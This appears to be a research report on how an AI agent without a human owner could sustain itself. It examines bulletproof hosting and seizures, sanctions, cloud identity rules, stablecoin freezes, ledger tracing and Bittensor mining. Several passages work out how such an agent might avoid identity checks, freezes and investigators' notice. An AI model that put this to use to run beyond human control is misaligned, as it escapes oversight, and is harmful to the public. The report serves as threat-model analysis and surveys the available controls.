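An agent that earned money from honest coding work would have little need for a bulletproof host, because nobody would complain about it. A privacy-minded host might keep it as a customer for as long as it paid. An agent that earned money from phishing or fraud would attract complaints, and a law-abiding host would remove it.

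Even hosts that aren't bulletproof can lose their machines without warning. In October 2026, Amsterdam police took a server belonging to Autistici/Inventati, a dissolved hacker network that had provided online services to left-wing political groups. According to *Police quietly seize left-wing activist server for US government* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the police made no public announcement, and a spokesperson said a copy of the server's contents would go straight to the United States.

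### The companies behind a small host

A small host owns little of what it sells. It often leases its servers, or puts its own in someone else's data centre. It needs internet addresses, which regional registries allocate and other companies lease out. It also needs an upstream network to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, a domain name, and a way to collect payment. Any of these suppliers can cut off the host, and with it all its customers.

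A bulletproof host can replace its network's identifying number faster than a data centre full of servers. Every independent network on the internet has such a number, and defenders can use it to block all of the network's traffic. CISA warns that a bulletproof host can get a new number from a registry in two to five business days and move its IP addresses to it.

Hosts can also spread the risk by reselling other companies' machines. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian et al., 2019) examines databases that Dutch police seized from the bulletproof host MaxiDed. MaxiDed had become a marketplace for servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies, so losing any one of them would have done little damage. But its profit margins were so thin that a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable.

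CyberBunker, by contrast, ran its servers in its own building, a former military bunker in Germany. Police raided it in September 2019, about six years after its operator bought the bunker. *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021) examines the host's domains and traffic, and finds that an established method of spotting bulletproof hosts from internet routing data would have missed it. Such methods can't give a reliable count of these hosts.

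The joint guidance recommends that internet providers verify the identity of companies that lease infrastructure from them, which might include hosts that never check their own customers. It suggests requiring authenticated proof of identity, a one-cent bank payment, and a confirmation code. The customer must send the code back, because some bulletproof hosts use contact details that can only receive messages. The guidance also proposes that providers agree to block a host's malicious addresses for a set time, such as 90 days, and repeat the block until the abusive customers are gone. Providers do not have to follow these recommendations.

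### Sanctions in 2025

When the United States sanctions a hosting company, it freezes any property the company has in the country or that Americans hold for it. Americans generally can't buy from the company or sell to it, and the same rules apply to any business in which it holds a stake of 50% or more. An American data centre or IP address broker must therefore drop the company as a customer, but the sanctions don't shut down its servers in Russia.

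Four cases in 2025 followed this pattern. The United States, Australia and the UK sanctioned Zservers on 11 February (Baker McKenzie, *US, Australia and UK impose first coordinated sanctions under Trump Administration*). Britain also sanctioned people connected to Zservers and a front company (UK government, *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network*). The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries in May. The United States sanctioned Aeza Group in July, and it sanctioned Media Land in November (Associated Press, *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations*, 2025).

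| Host | Date and governments | Who was on the list | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zservers | 11 February: Australia, UK, US | The host; on the British list, six members and the front company XHOST | Dutch police took 127 servers offline the same week |
| Stark Industries | 20 May: EU | The host, its owner and its chief executive | Service continued under a new name |
| Aeza Group | 1 July: US | The host, three related companies and four leaders | Aeza moved to another network and used a new front company |
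| Media Land | 19 November: Australia, UK, US | The host, three leaders and three related businesses | Unclear |

Aeza, a company in St Petersburg, hosted ransomware groups, password-stealing programs, and BlackSprut, a Russian drug marketplace. It leased internet addresses to criminals through a British branch, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. Russian police had arrested its chief executive and its general director over BlackSprut, leaving a third owner to run the company.

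After the sanctions, the security company Silent Push detected Aeza's infrastructure moving to a different network. In November, the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore, which The Record describes as a front company for Aeza. The authorities took four and a half months to name Hypercore, and Aeza could move to another front company in the same way.

In the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025), the head of Britain's cybercrime unit said that sanctions against Media Land would "inhibit" criminals' ability to plan and carry out their schemes, but did not say that the host would close.

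### How Stark Industries carried on

Stark Industries registered in Britain on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Its London address was a maildrop, but it rented out servers around the world. The European Union accused it of hiding Russian state-backed cyberattacks and disinformation from European police and security agencies.

KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reports that Stark's owners knew of the planned EU sanctions listing about 12 days in advance, because Moldovan and EU media had revealed it. Stark's network then passed to a Dutch company, WorkTitans, which sold the service as "the.hosting".

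Accounts differ on when this happened. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) puts the transfer in the days before the listing, but an earlier article on the same site dates the new name to 24 June, five weeks after the listing. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), Dutch investigators say much of the equipment changed hands shortly after the listing. These could be separate steps in one move. The timing matters because investigators believe WorkTitans was a front for the sanctioned owners, but one of the two men they later arrested says the hardware and customers moved before the sanctions and nobody was trying to evade them.

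Such a move is easy, according to Recorded Future (2025), because a host that controls its own network numbers and address blocks can put them under a new company name and keep operating, unless the registry that allocated them (RIPE NCC in Europe) intervenes. Recorded Future concludes that regional sanctions alone can't stop a host of Stark's size.

The new company had a weakness, however. All its traffic reached the internet through one upstream provider, MIRhosting, which the EU had not sanctioned.

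### Police seizures in 2026

On 18 May 2026, Dutch financial investigators arrested two men, one linked to each of these companies, on suspicion of violating sanctions. They searched three businesses and two data centres and seized more than 800 servers. MIRhosting then paused its service to WorkTitans. Any remaining servers would have lost their internet connection unless WorkTitans found another upstream provider. MIRhosting's operator denies supporting cybercrime or evading sanctions. A newspaper had reported that MIRhosting's services were used to influence Danish elections, but the company says it found no sign of this.

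The.hosting told customers that the data on the servers was lost and unrecoverable. An agent that had kept its only notes and wallet key on one of those machines would have lost both its memory and its money, whether or not the owners were legally guilty.

By then, the business had operated for four years and three months under its two names. CyberBunker lasted about six years in its bunker. These hosts grew large enough to attract investigators, so their lifespans can't be treated as average. Smaller hosts may disappear much sooner because they run out of money, or last longer because nobody notices them.

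On 27 October, American prosecutors announced that they had seized the website of Virtualine, a host that also operated under five other names. The U.S. Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) describes an "additional protection plan" that Virtualine advertised in March. Under the plan, after an official request from the police, the host would move the customer's server to a shell company with no visible connection to Virtualine and switch it back on.

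Virtualine told customers that it banned images of child abuse, but prosecutors allege that it knowingly hosted a site that sold them. In *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, Martin (2026) reports complaints from authorities in three countries. Prosecutors wrote on the day of the seizure that Virtualine was still hosting a second site for the same customer.

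The seizure therefore took down Virtualine's public website, but it did not show what had happened to the company's servers. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, makes the same point in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026). A new customer would have trouble finding the host, but an existing customer might notice no change.

On the same day, Dutch police seized about 50 servers from a data centre in Limburg that also housed legitimate customers' machines. The seized servers belonged to a bulletproof host that the police didn't name. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime*, reports that officers obtained information on more than 3,000 customers and began looking for them. Nobody has confirmed whether this host was Virtualine.

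Payments to bulletproof hosts also leave a trail on the public ledger. An agent that paid one would link its own wallet to the host, and companies that screen wallets might then refuse its money. TRM Labs tracks dozens of these hosts, and Virtualine received almost a fifth of the illicit money that reached them in 2026. One Russian drug marketplace accounted for nearly 44% of the direct payments to Virtualine, and a sextortion scheme for nearly 17%.

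### Ordinary servers at ordinary prices

A small VPS with a few gigabytes of memory typically costs about $5 to $20 a month, and a whole server without a GPU costs about $50 to a few hundred dollars. Bulletproof hosts charge more for riskier customers. Goncharov (2015), in *Criminal Hideouts for Lease*, found prices from a few dollars a month for low-risk content to $300 or more for high-risk content. Those prices are over a decade old, but riskier customers probably still pay more, since the host is charging for risk as much as for equipment.

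Police seized about 50 servers in Limburg, 127 at Zservers and more than 800 at Stark's successor, which gives some idea of the hosts' scale. If all 3,000 customers in Limburg had been active at once, about 60 would have shared each server. Some had probably left long before the seizure, but even a third of them would have meant about 20 per server, so the host would mostly have been selling small shares of ordinary servers.

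There is little evidence that these hosts have data-centre GPUs. Officials' descriptions of Aeza, Stark and Virtualine mention servers, internet addresses and domain names. Their customers ran websites, sent spam and controlled malware, none of which needs a GPU. This doesn't prove that the hosts have no GPUs, because officials had no particular reason to mention them, but GPUs would be a large expense for such a host. If each of the Limburg host's 3,000 customers had paid $10 a month, it would have earned $360,000 a year, roughly what eight B300s cost for a year at November's reserved prices. A host that might lose its equipment in a raid has good reason to avoid anything so expensive. Three of the four hosts that governments sanctioned in 2025 are Russian, and US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to Russia.

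A host could resell GPUs from a conventional cloud, as GPU.net did, but a customer spending $12,000 a week would get more of the cloud company's attention than one spending $10 a month.

### What an agent could run on one

A small VPS is enough for an agent's control program, notes and files. One costing $10 a month would take a little over 1% of the income of an agent that earned $200 a week. Unless the agent had altered an open-weight model, it would have little need to store the weights there, since it could download them again.

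An ordinary server can also run a small model without a GPU, because its processor can read the weights from main memory. The limit is again memory bandwidth, about 50 GB per second on a modest server compared with 1,000 GB per second on an RTX 4090.

| Model | Weights at 4.25 bits | Read per token | Most tokens per second at 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 GB | 14 GB | 3.5 |
| Qwen4 35B A3B | 19 GB | 1.6 GB | 31 |

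The second model is faster because it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Each needs a dedicated server with perhaps 32 GB of memory, since customers who share a machine also share its bandwidth.

Reading is a bigger problem for an agent than writing, because it has to process web pages, files and its own notes before it can respond. Each input token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 10,000-token prompt takes the second model about 60 trillion operations. A processor that sustains a trillion operations a second would take a minute to produce the first word. An agent could still do simple work that isn't urgent this way, at a very low cost.

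Such machines cannot run Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights would need a server with about 2 TB of memory. Servers of that size are rare and have become more expensive during the memory shortage. Even with a memory bandwidth of 500 GB per second, the server could produce at most 3.6 tokens a second, since each token requires reading 137 GB. To use a model of this class, an agent would have to buy inference from a provider.

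That company might not accept the agent's traffic. The joint guidance advises networks to filter the addresses of bulletproof hosts and points them to free blocklists, one of which covers 1,000 networks. Filters can also block innocent customers who share a network with criminals, so CISA tells defenders to weigh that risk before deciding whether to block a whole network, a range of addresses or a single address. An agent on a host with a bad reputation could have a working server and money but still be unable to reach the model seller or its clients.

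## Customer-identification rules and stablecoin freezes

Marketplaces and hosting companies mostly decide how much to ask renters about their identity. Governments can limit that choice by requiring sellers of computing to identify their customers, as the United States proposed in 2024. They can also require payment companies to block an agent's money, and the United States passed a law on this in 2025.

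### The American proposal of January 2024

The US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The bureau's main concern was hackers who rent American servers for an attack and move to new ones before investigators can identify them.

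The rule would cover any "U.S. person" offering "infrastructure as a service", which means processing, storage or other basic computing on which customers can run software they choose. This includes VPSs, whole physical servers and free trials. The rule would also cover American companies that resell someone else's servers. The draft sets no minimum size for the seller or the order. Under the 2021 executive order behind the proposal, a US person is a citizen, a permanent resident, a company organised under US law or anyone located in the country.

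Selling inference on a fixed model probably falls outside this definition, because the customer sends text and can't install anything. An agent that rented a VPS and bought its inference would then face the check only at the VPS, the easiest part of its operation to replace. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* describes the coverage as broader than "cloud", but VOVE ID sells identity checks and so benefits from a broad reading.

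Sellers would collect each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, IP addresses, and means and source of payment. They would have to verify the identities of only foreign customers and those customers' foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is someone who controls a customer or owns at least 25% of it. Each seller could choose its verification method, provided it formed a reasonable belief about the customer's identity. It would also need a procedure for customers it couldn't verify, such as refusing the account or monitoring it more closely.

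A self-sustaining agent has no beneficial owner, so a truthful application would give the seller nobody to verify. If an agent opened an account anyway, the seller would have to keep the agent's records for two years after the account was closed or last used, which could help investigators.

The proposal would also have made cloud companies report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The bureau planned to set the technical threshold later. A 2023 executive order had set an interim threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. The 16 H200s that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 200 years at full theoretical speed to reach it. The bureau defined training as a process by which a model learns from data, so an agent that only ran a finished model would not trigger a report.

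The comment period closed in April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and for most of the duties concerning foreign resellers, but the identity checks rest on the 2021 order, which he signed at the end of his first term. AGORA, a policy database, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. In 2026, VOVE ID still described the final rule as unpublished.

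### Which sellers the rule would reach

The table applies the draft's definitions to the kinds of seller an agent might use.

| Seller | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Almost certainly | It is an American company that contracts with renters |
| A person in the US renting out a gaming card on Akash | Yes, read literally | The definition has no minimum size |
| A foreign supplier abroad on Akash | No | The supplier is not a US person |
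| A foreign host with its own servers abroad | No | Neither the company nor the servers are American |
| A foreign host reselling American servers | Indirectly | The American company would have to require identity checks from it |

Vast.ai might argue that the rule excludes some of its machines, such as a Czech supplier's computer in Czechia, because the draft defines an American product as one that a US person owns or that operates in the United States. But Vast.ai sells access to that computer under its own contract, and the bureau planned to treat resold services as separate products. If the bureau applied the rule to the whole marketplace, regulating that one company would cover customers renting from more than 1,000 suppliers.

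On Akash, the duty would fall on each American supplier separately. By the bureau's lowest estimates, checking customers, updating the written programme and certifying it would cost each seller about $10,000 a year. An RTX 4090 that was never idle would earn about $4,200 a year at November's median price. A home supplier would have to charge far more, leave the market or ignore the rule. The bureau probably didn't have home suppliers in mind, because it estimated the number of affected sellers from 25 core cloud companies and 1,812 telecommunications resellers.

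Customer-identification rules would be more practical to apply to a company that rents out Akash machines through its own website than to the blockchain's validators. The validators only record transactions, so they would probably not count as sellers of computing.

The draft's two "special measures" would let Commerce restrict American cloud accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a country where many customers or resellers use American servers for attacks. Neither measure would affect a foreign host's own machines. The draft also excludes American cloud companies' foreign subsidiaries.

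### Cost, privacy and customers moving abroad

The bureau had received 21 comments on an earlier outline of the rule in 2021. Most commenters expected substantial costs. Some thought skilled attackers would get past any identity check, and others warned that the special measures would drive foreign customers to companies outside the United States.

The bureau estimated that checking a new account would cost a seller $39 in staff time. A host charging $10 a month would need almost four months of revenue to recover that. Software can check documents for much less, but small companies would still have to write and maintain a customer-identification programme. i2Coalition, an association of hosts, cloud companies and domain registrars, said in its response to the draft, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), that most of its members are small or medium-sized.

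The bureau assumed that each seller would have to check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year, but Vast.ai's paying customers rose by more than 13,000 in the year to March 2026. Checking them all at $39 each would cost about $500,000, or about 4% of Vast.ai's annual revenue if it takes in $1 million a month. Vast.ai could probably afford that, especially since some of those customers are American and wouldn't need verification.

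To reduce the burden of customer identification, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed letting sellers design checks to suit their own risks and letting American resellers adopt a larger company's programme. Sellers with good security practices could apply for an exemption. The bureau also noted in its announcement that other industries already had similar requirements.

Some commenters worried about European and Californian privacy law. The bureau dropped the idea of verifying national identification numbers and proposed limits on which employees could see customers' records. But sellers would still have to collect data from Americans to tell them apart from foreigners, so the rule would reduce privacy for Americans as well as for the foreigners it targeted.

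A rule that covers only American companies does not easily address the warning that customers would move abroad. Losing access to American sellers would matter little to an agent that needed only a small server, but an agent that needed linked servers with recent GPUs would have far fewer sellers to choose from.

### Remote access to advanced chips

More recent American rules on rented computing concern China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not considered selling computing power over the internet an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to import.

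Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop such customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Under the bureau's export rules, being aware of a high probability of such use counts as knowing.

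Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that work as a unit. An H200 rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The 16 H200s for one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro are about 2% of that.

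An agent without a sponsor has no headquarters or parent company. The rule could still affect it indirectly, because data centres that have to establish who owns their large customers may ask small ones the same questions. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, requires buyers in China that receive certain advanced chips under licence to use "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. These customer checks apply to chips in Chinese data centres and not to American marketplaces.

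Congress has considered going further. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote use of controlled chips. In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. A marketplace that noticed an agent with no apparent owner might not know whether this counted as suspected misuse by a foreign adversary, and it would have no duty to report it.

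### Rules in the EU, Britain and China

The European Union has no general requirement for cloud companies to identify their customers. Its Digital Services Act requires many online marketplaces to identify the traders who sell to consumers through them, with an exemption for small companies. On a GPU marketplace, the traders would be the suppliers, so the law would add to the checks on suppliers, who already face more than renters. EU rules on electronic evidence, in force since August 2026, let authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over data, normally within ten days, but they don't require the provider to collect customers' names.

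Britain has no equivalent of the American proposal either. Its network-security rules deal with how well cloud companies protect their systems and report incidents.

China has the strictest rules. Its cybersecurity law requires providers of internet access and various other online services to get users' real identities, and the large Chinese cloud providers require real-name registration for servers on the mainland. China has also banned cryptocurrency trading since 2021. An agent that could pay only in cryptocurrency would find it much harder to rent servers there openly.

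### How an issuer freezes coins

The two largest dollar stablecoins are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Each runs as a program on a blockchain that records how much every address holds. The program contains a list of blocked addresses, which only the issuer can change, and rejects any payment from an address on the list. The owner still has the private key but can't use it to move the frozen coins. Tether can also destroy frozen coins and issue replacements to a victim or a government.

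Issuers usually freeze coins in response to sanctions lists, court orders or police requests. Tether often freezes coins when police ask it to, while Circle generally waits for a legal obligation. The tracing company AMLBot counted about $3.3 billion in USDT that Tether froze at 7,268 addresses from 2023 to 2025, and $109 million in USDC that Circle froze at 372 addresses. In February 2026, Tether said it had frozen about $4.2 billion since launch, a small share of the more than $180 billion of USDT then in circulation.

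The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, turns a partly voluntary practice into a legal duty. American issuers must run anti-money-laundering and sanctions programmes, be technically able to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions, and obey lawful orders to do so. American exchanges may offer a foreign issuer's coins only if the issuer is able and willing to comply with such orders. The law takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

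The Act requires issuers to identify their own account holders, who are mostly companies that buy or redeem coins directly, but not everyone who later receives the coins. A client could pay an agent in USDC, and the agent could spend it on a server without becoming Circle's customer.

After a freeze, the agent's computers would keep running until any prepaid credit ran out, and then the agent would need other money. An agent also can't go to court to recover its coins, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person.

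### Exchanges and the public ledger

Exchanges in the United States, the EU and many other places must check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Under the "travel rule", they must also pass on the names of the sender and recipient when they send coins to another exchange. The American rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more, and the EU has applied its version to transfers of any size since the end of 2024.

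An agent that earns cryptocurrency and uses it to pay for computing may never need an exchange, but its clients and suppliers usually do. Clients have to buy the coins somewhere, and suppliers have to sell some to pay for electricity. Exchanges therefore have the names of people who deal with the agent, even though nobody has a name for the agent itself.

Investigators can use the ledger to connect these records. Tracing companies label addresses that belong to known exchanges, hosts and criminals, and use payment patterns to infer which other addresses have the same owner. An investigator could follow an agent's rent to a supplier's exchange account, get the supplier's name from the exchange, and ask the supplier which machine the payment was for. On Akash, the blockchain records which address leased from which supplier. On Vast.ai, the payment leads to a payment company, and an investigator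 would need the marketplace's records to identify the supplier and the machine.

The public trail of a payment usually ends at an exchange, because exchanges pool their customers' coins. Investigators then need the exchange's own records, which a foreign exchange may be slow to provide. Inferences about which addresses share an owner can also be wrong. Even a perfect trace would not show whether a person or a program sent the money.

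### Coins that nobody can freeze

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so no company can freeze a balance at a private address. Exchanges and payment companies can still refuse coins from addresses they distrust.

Many hosts and marketplaces accept bitcoin but set rents in dollars, so a fall in bitcoin's price can deplete an agent's savings. Bitcoin fell from about $126,000 in early October 2025 to about $81,000 in late November. If an agent held $1,000 in bitcoin at the peak and needed $200 a week, its reserve would have shrunk from five weeks' costs to little more than three before it spent anything. This is a bad case, and the price can also rise, but an agent with thin margins can't wait for a recovery. The tokens of small computing networks tend to swing even more in price and can be used in fewer places.

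Stablecoins avoid most of this risk, and most x402 payments use them. They are the most convenient money for an agent, but also the easiest for a company to block.

### Noticing an agent without a sponsor

An identity check at sign-up can block an agent before anyone suspects it, but the check fails if a person lends the agent their identity. That person would then be responsible for the account. Freezing and tracing start only after someone has singled out an address and linked it to the agent.

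An investigator is unlikely to identify a self-sustaining agent from the ledger alone. Regular small payments at all hours could come from an agent, but also from a trading program or a company's automated billing. Thousands of businesses now pay for their own agents, so the investigator would also have to establish that no person or company was running this one. Better leads would come from those who can see more than payments, such as an inference provider that reads the agent's requests, a developer that finds a copy of its model missing, or a client who discovers that a contractor doesn't exist.

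Even then, an authority would need legal grounds to order a freeze, such as fraud, hacking or a sanctions violation. Renting a server is not in itself a crime, so an honest agent might give an issuer no legal reason to act, although the issuer's terms may let it freeze coins anyway.

An agent that handled more money would be more likely to draw scrutiny. The addresses that Tether froze from 2023 to 2025 held about $450,000 on average, though a few very large cases probably inflate that figure. An agent with a small server and a few hundred dollars is far below the sums that usually attract investigators. An agent that ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on eight B300s would spend about $650,000 a year at November's prices, which would give its suppliers, their exchanges and the tracing companies more reason to ask where the money came from.

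## Bittensor: tokens paid for serving AI models

Bittensor is a cryptocurrency network that pays people in newly created tokens for AI work, such as running models for customers or renting out GPUs. Anyone with a wallet can pay a fee and join without giving a name. An AI agent might therefore try to sustain itself by renting GPUs, serving a model on them, and selling the tokens it earns to pay the rent.

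The network has 128 subnets, and each organises one kind of work. A subnet's miners do the work and its validators test and score it, under rules that the subnet's owner writes. Bittensor miners compete for validators' scores, whereas Pearl miners compete to find a winning number.

### How the network divides new tokens

Bittensor's main currency is TAO. Since February 2025, each subnet has also had its own token, which people trade for TAO in a pool, a program on the blockchain that holds a stock of both. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, gives the price of a subnet token as

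$$p = \frac{\tau}{\alpha}$$

where $\tau$ is the amount of TAO in the pool and $\alpha$ the number of subnet tokens. Buyers add TAO and take out subnet tokens, which raises the price, and sellers do the reverse. Bittensor now uses a slightly different formula that gives almost the same result.

The blockchain adds a block every 12 seconds. Until 14 December 2025, each block created one TAO. Each block now creates half a TAO, for a total of 3,600 TAO a day, according to Bittensor's *Emissions*. This new TAO goes into the subnets' pools, not to miners.

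Participants receive subnet tokens instead. Each subnet can create one per block for participants, or 7,200 a day. By default, 18% go to the subnet's owner, 41% to miners, and 41% to validators and their backers. A subnet's miners therefore share up to 2,952 tokens a day. Gaspar points out in *State of Bittensor* that the halving of TAO in December didn't change that number. It did slow the flow of TAO into the pools where miners sell their tokens.

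Validators' scores determine how much of the miners' share each miner gets. About every 72 minutes, the blockchain combines the scores, giving more weight to validators with more stake (tokens that they and their backers have deposited). For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, and cuts any higher score to that level.

Bittensor's documentation includes an example with three validators, who hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake. The largest wants to give one miner 60% of the pay, while the others would give it 20% and 10%. The software cuts the 60% to 20%, and the miner ends up with 26% of the pay instead of the 33.5% a plain weighted average would have given it. This rule limits how much validators with a minority of the stake can raise a favoured miner's pay, but it can't restrain validators who together hold most of the stake.

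### From a new token to dollars

Targon, a subnet that rents out servers, shows how a miner gets paid. The steps below use Bittensor's August 2026 figures for Targon and that month's TAO price of $212, taken from *TAO*, a user-made dashboard on DefiLlama.

1. In 72 minutes, Targon creates 360 tokens for participants, and 147.6 of them go to miners.
2. A miner with 1% of the total score receives 1.476 tokens.
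3. The miner trades them in the pool at 0.0566 TAO each and gets 0.0835 TAO.
4. The miner sells the TAO on an exchange for $17.71.

This comes to about $354 a day, enough to rent three H200s at November's median price. The money comes from whoever buys the tokens, not directly from Targon's customers.

A large sale gets a worse price, because each token sold lowers the price of the next. Targon's pool held 2.4 million tokens, so a sale of 1.476 had almost no effect on the price. Many pools are much smaller. Gaspar reports that in May only four subnets had pools deep enough for a $1 million trade to move the price by no more than 2%. Maymin tested a strategy of buying small subnets' tokens and found it practical only with less than $10,000. At $100,000, trading costs exceeded the gains.

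Steady selling by miners also lowers a token's price unless others keep buying. Chutes, Bittensor's largest subnet by market value, had about $34.6 million of TAO in its pool on 26 November, when its token cost $10.83, according to DefiLlama. At that price, the pool would have held about 3.2 million Chutes tokens. If miners sold their 2,952 tokens every day for a year and nothing else changed, the price would fall by about 44%.

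### What Chutes, Targon and Lium need from miners

Chutes runs open-weight models and sells the output. According to its guide, miners must use whole physical servers or virtual machines with fixed internet addresses, and machines from RunPod and Vast.ai won't work. Chutes also recommends about as much ordinary memory as GPU memory, which is more than 1.1 TB for a server with eight H200s. A miner also needs a separate server, without a GPU, to manage the others.

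By June 2026, Chutes had moved all its work to hardware with confidential computing, according to Agar's *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris*. The supported chips are the H100 generation, the RTX Pro 6000, and the B200 and B300, so an agent with a rented RTX 4090 can't take part. The guide still suggests running some cheap GPUs, but this advice seems out of date.

Targon uses similar protections. Its *Intel Whitepaper* explains that it relies on security features in Intel and Nvidia chips to check miners' machines. Targon rents out H200s and ordinary processors, according to TAO Times. Lium also rents out GPUs.

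A typical subnet has room for 192 miners and 64 validators, according to Bittensor. The number of miners is a poor measure of the number of GPUs, because one miner can run many servers. Chutes advises miners to add machines to a single account, since a second account would only compete with the first.

Other token networks advertise far more hardware. D-Central's *Decentralized Compute & DePIN Networks*, from June 2026, lists more than 440,000 GPU containers for Aethir. Aethir reported this figure itself, and like its earlier total, it is a poor guide to how many whole GPUs are in use.

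### How much customers use and pay

Estimates of Chutes' volume differ widely. *Own Your Mind* contrasts a widely repeated figure of 160 billion tokens of text, apparently per day, with a more recent 6.8 billion, and can't establish whether usage collapsed or the larger figure was never accurate. Chutes itself reported that in the six weeks to 20 March it processed 45% fewer tokens and its revenue fell by a quarter (Agar, 2026, *From Volume to Value*).

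Chutes's revenue allows a rough check of its token volume. It took in $388,111 in August, or about $12,500 a day. That month it charged $0.44 per million input tokens and $1.32 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash (Chutes, 2026). If every customer paid those prices, the revenue would correspond to between 9 and 28 billion tokens a day. Subscribers may pay less per token, so the true volume could be higher.

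Chutes' income grew from nothing in March 2025 to about $6 million a year by early October, according to TAO Daily's *From $0 to $6M, Chutes Achieves Explosive Revenue Growth*. It has since fallen, with DefiLlama's monthly totals dropping from between $440,000 and $496,000 in January to May 2026 to between $375,000 and $389,000 in June to August. The September figure of $73,615 probably covers only part of the month. In *Last Week in Chutes* (Agar, 2026), the company announced that "monetization hit an all-time high" in July, but DefiLlama's revenue figure for July was lower than for any month from January to May. The company may have meant revenue per token.

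The table shows the estimated value of the miners' tokens in mid-2026, assuming each subnet paid out the full default share. The Chutes and Lium prices come from CoinGecko, and the Targon price comes from the August figures above.

| Subnet | What it sells | Token price | Miners' tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | Inference | $15.79 | $46,600 |
| Targon | Server rental | $12.00 | $35,400 |
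| Lium | GPU rental | $11.41 | $33,700 |
| Total | | | $115,700 |

Chutes' revenue in July was about $12,300 a day, so its miners received tokens worth 3.8 times what customers paid. Miners, validators and the owner together received tokens worth more than nine times what customers paid.

The other two subnets, Targon and Lium, may be closer to covering their costs. TAO Daily's *Bittensor's AI Compute Subnets Collectively Reach $20M ARR* reports that by February the three had combined revenue of $20 million a year, or $55,000 a day. Chutes earned about $17,000 a day that month, which would leave $38,000 for Targon and Lium. Their miners' tokens were later worth 1.8 times that amount. This ratio is only approximate because TAO Daily covers Bittensor for its supporters and the figures come from different months.

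Critics have published much worse ratios. Own Your Mind cites a March estimate by the research firm Pine Analytics that Chutes earned $1.3 million to $2.4 million a year and received 22 to 40 times that in emission. DefiLlama's figure for Chutes' March revenue is equivalent to $5.3 million a year, which would reduce the ratio to about ten. Pine measured emission by the TAO that entered Chutes' pool, not by the subnet tokens that miners received.

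Some favourable figures are also unreliable. On its dashboard, DefiLlama repeats a claim that customers spent $43 million on AI services across Bittensor in the first quarter of 2026, but Chutes, the best known of those services, earned $1.4 million. Chutes, Targon and Lium together would have earned $5 million that quarter at a rate of $20 million a year.

### Who pays for cheap inference

Chutes' customers don't pay its miners directly. Gaspar reports that Chutes and Lium spend all or most of their revenue buying their own tokens. These purchases support the price at which miners sell theirs. In October 2025, Chutes planned to buy back as many tokens as its miners received. In July 2026, its revenue was enough to buy back about 26% of them. Others had to buy the rest, or the price would fall.

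This subsidy lets Chutes charge customers less than its miners' hardware costs to run. A supporter writing as defi0xjeff says its prices are 10% to 50% or more below those elsewhere, and credits both the token subsidy and competition among miners. The discount seems small compared with the 74% subsidy, so part of the subsidy probably pays for idle machines or miners' profits. Agar reports that removing less popular models in June greatly reduced idle hardware.

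The saving is hard to confirm. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a broad survey of the field by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), concludes that decentralised AI services still need more rigorous cost comparisons with centralised ones.

A fall in the token's price cuts miners' pay without lowering their rent. The Chutes token lost 35% in the 30 days to 26 November, which would have cut the daily value of the miners' share from about $49,000 to $32,000 while on-demand GPU prices stayed high. Miners who can't cover their costs leave, and the subnet then has to charge more or serve less.

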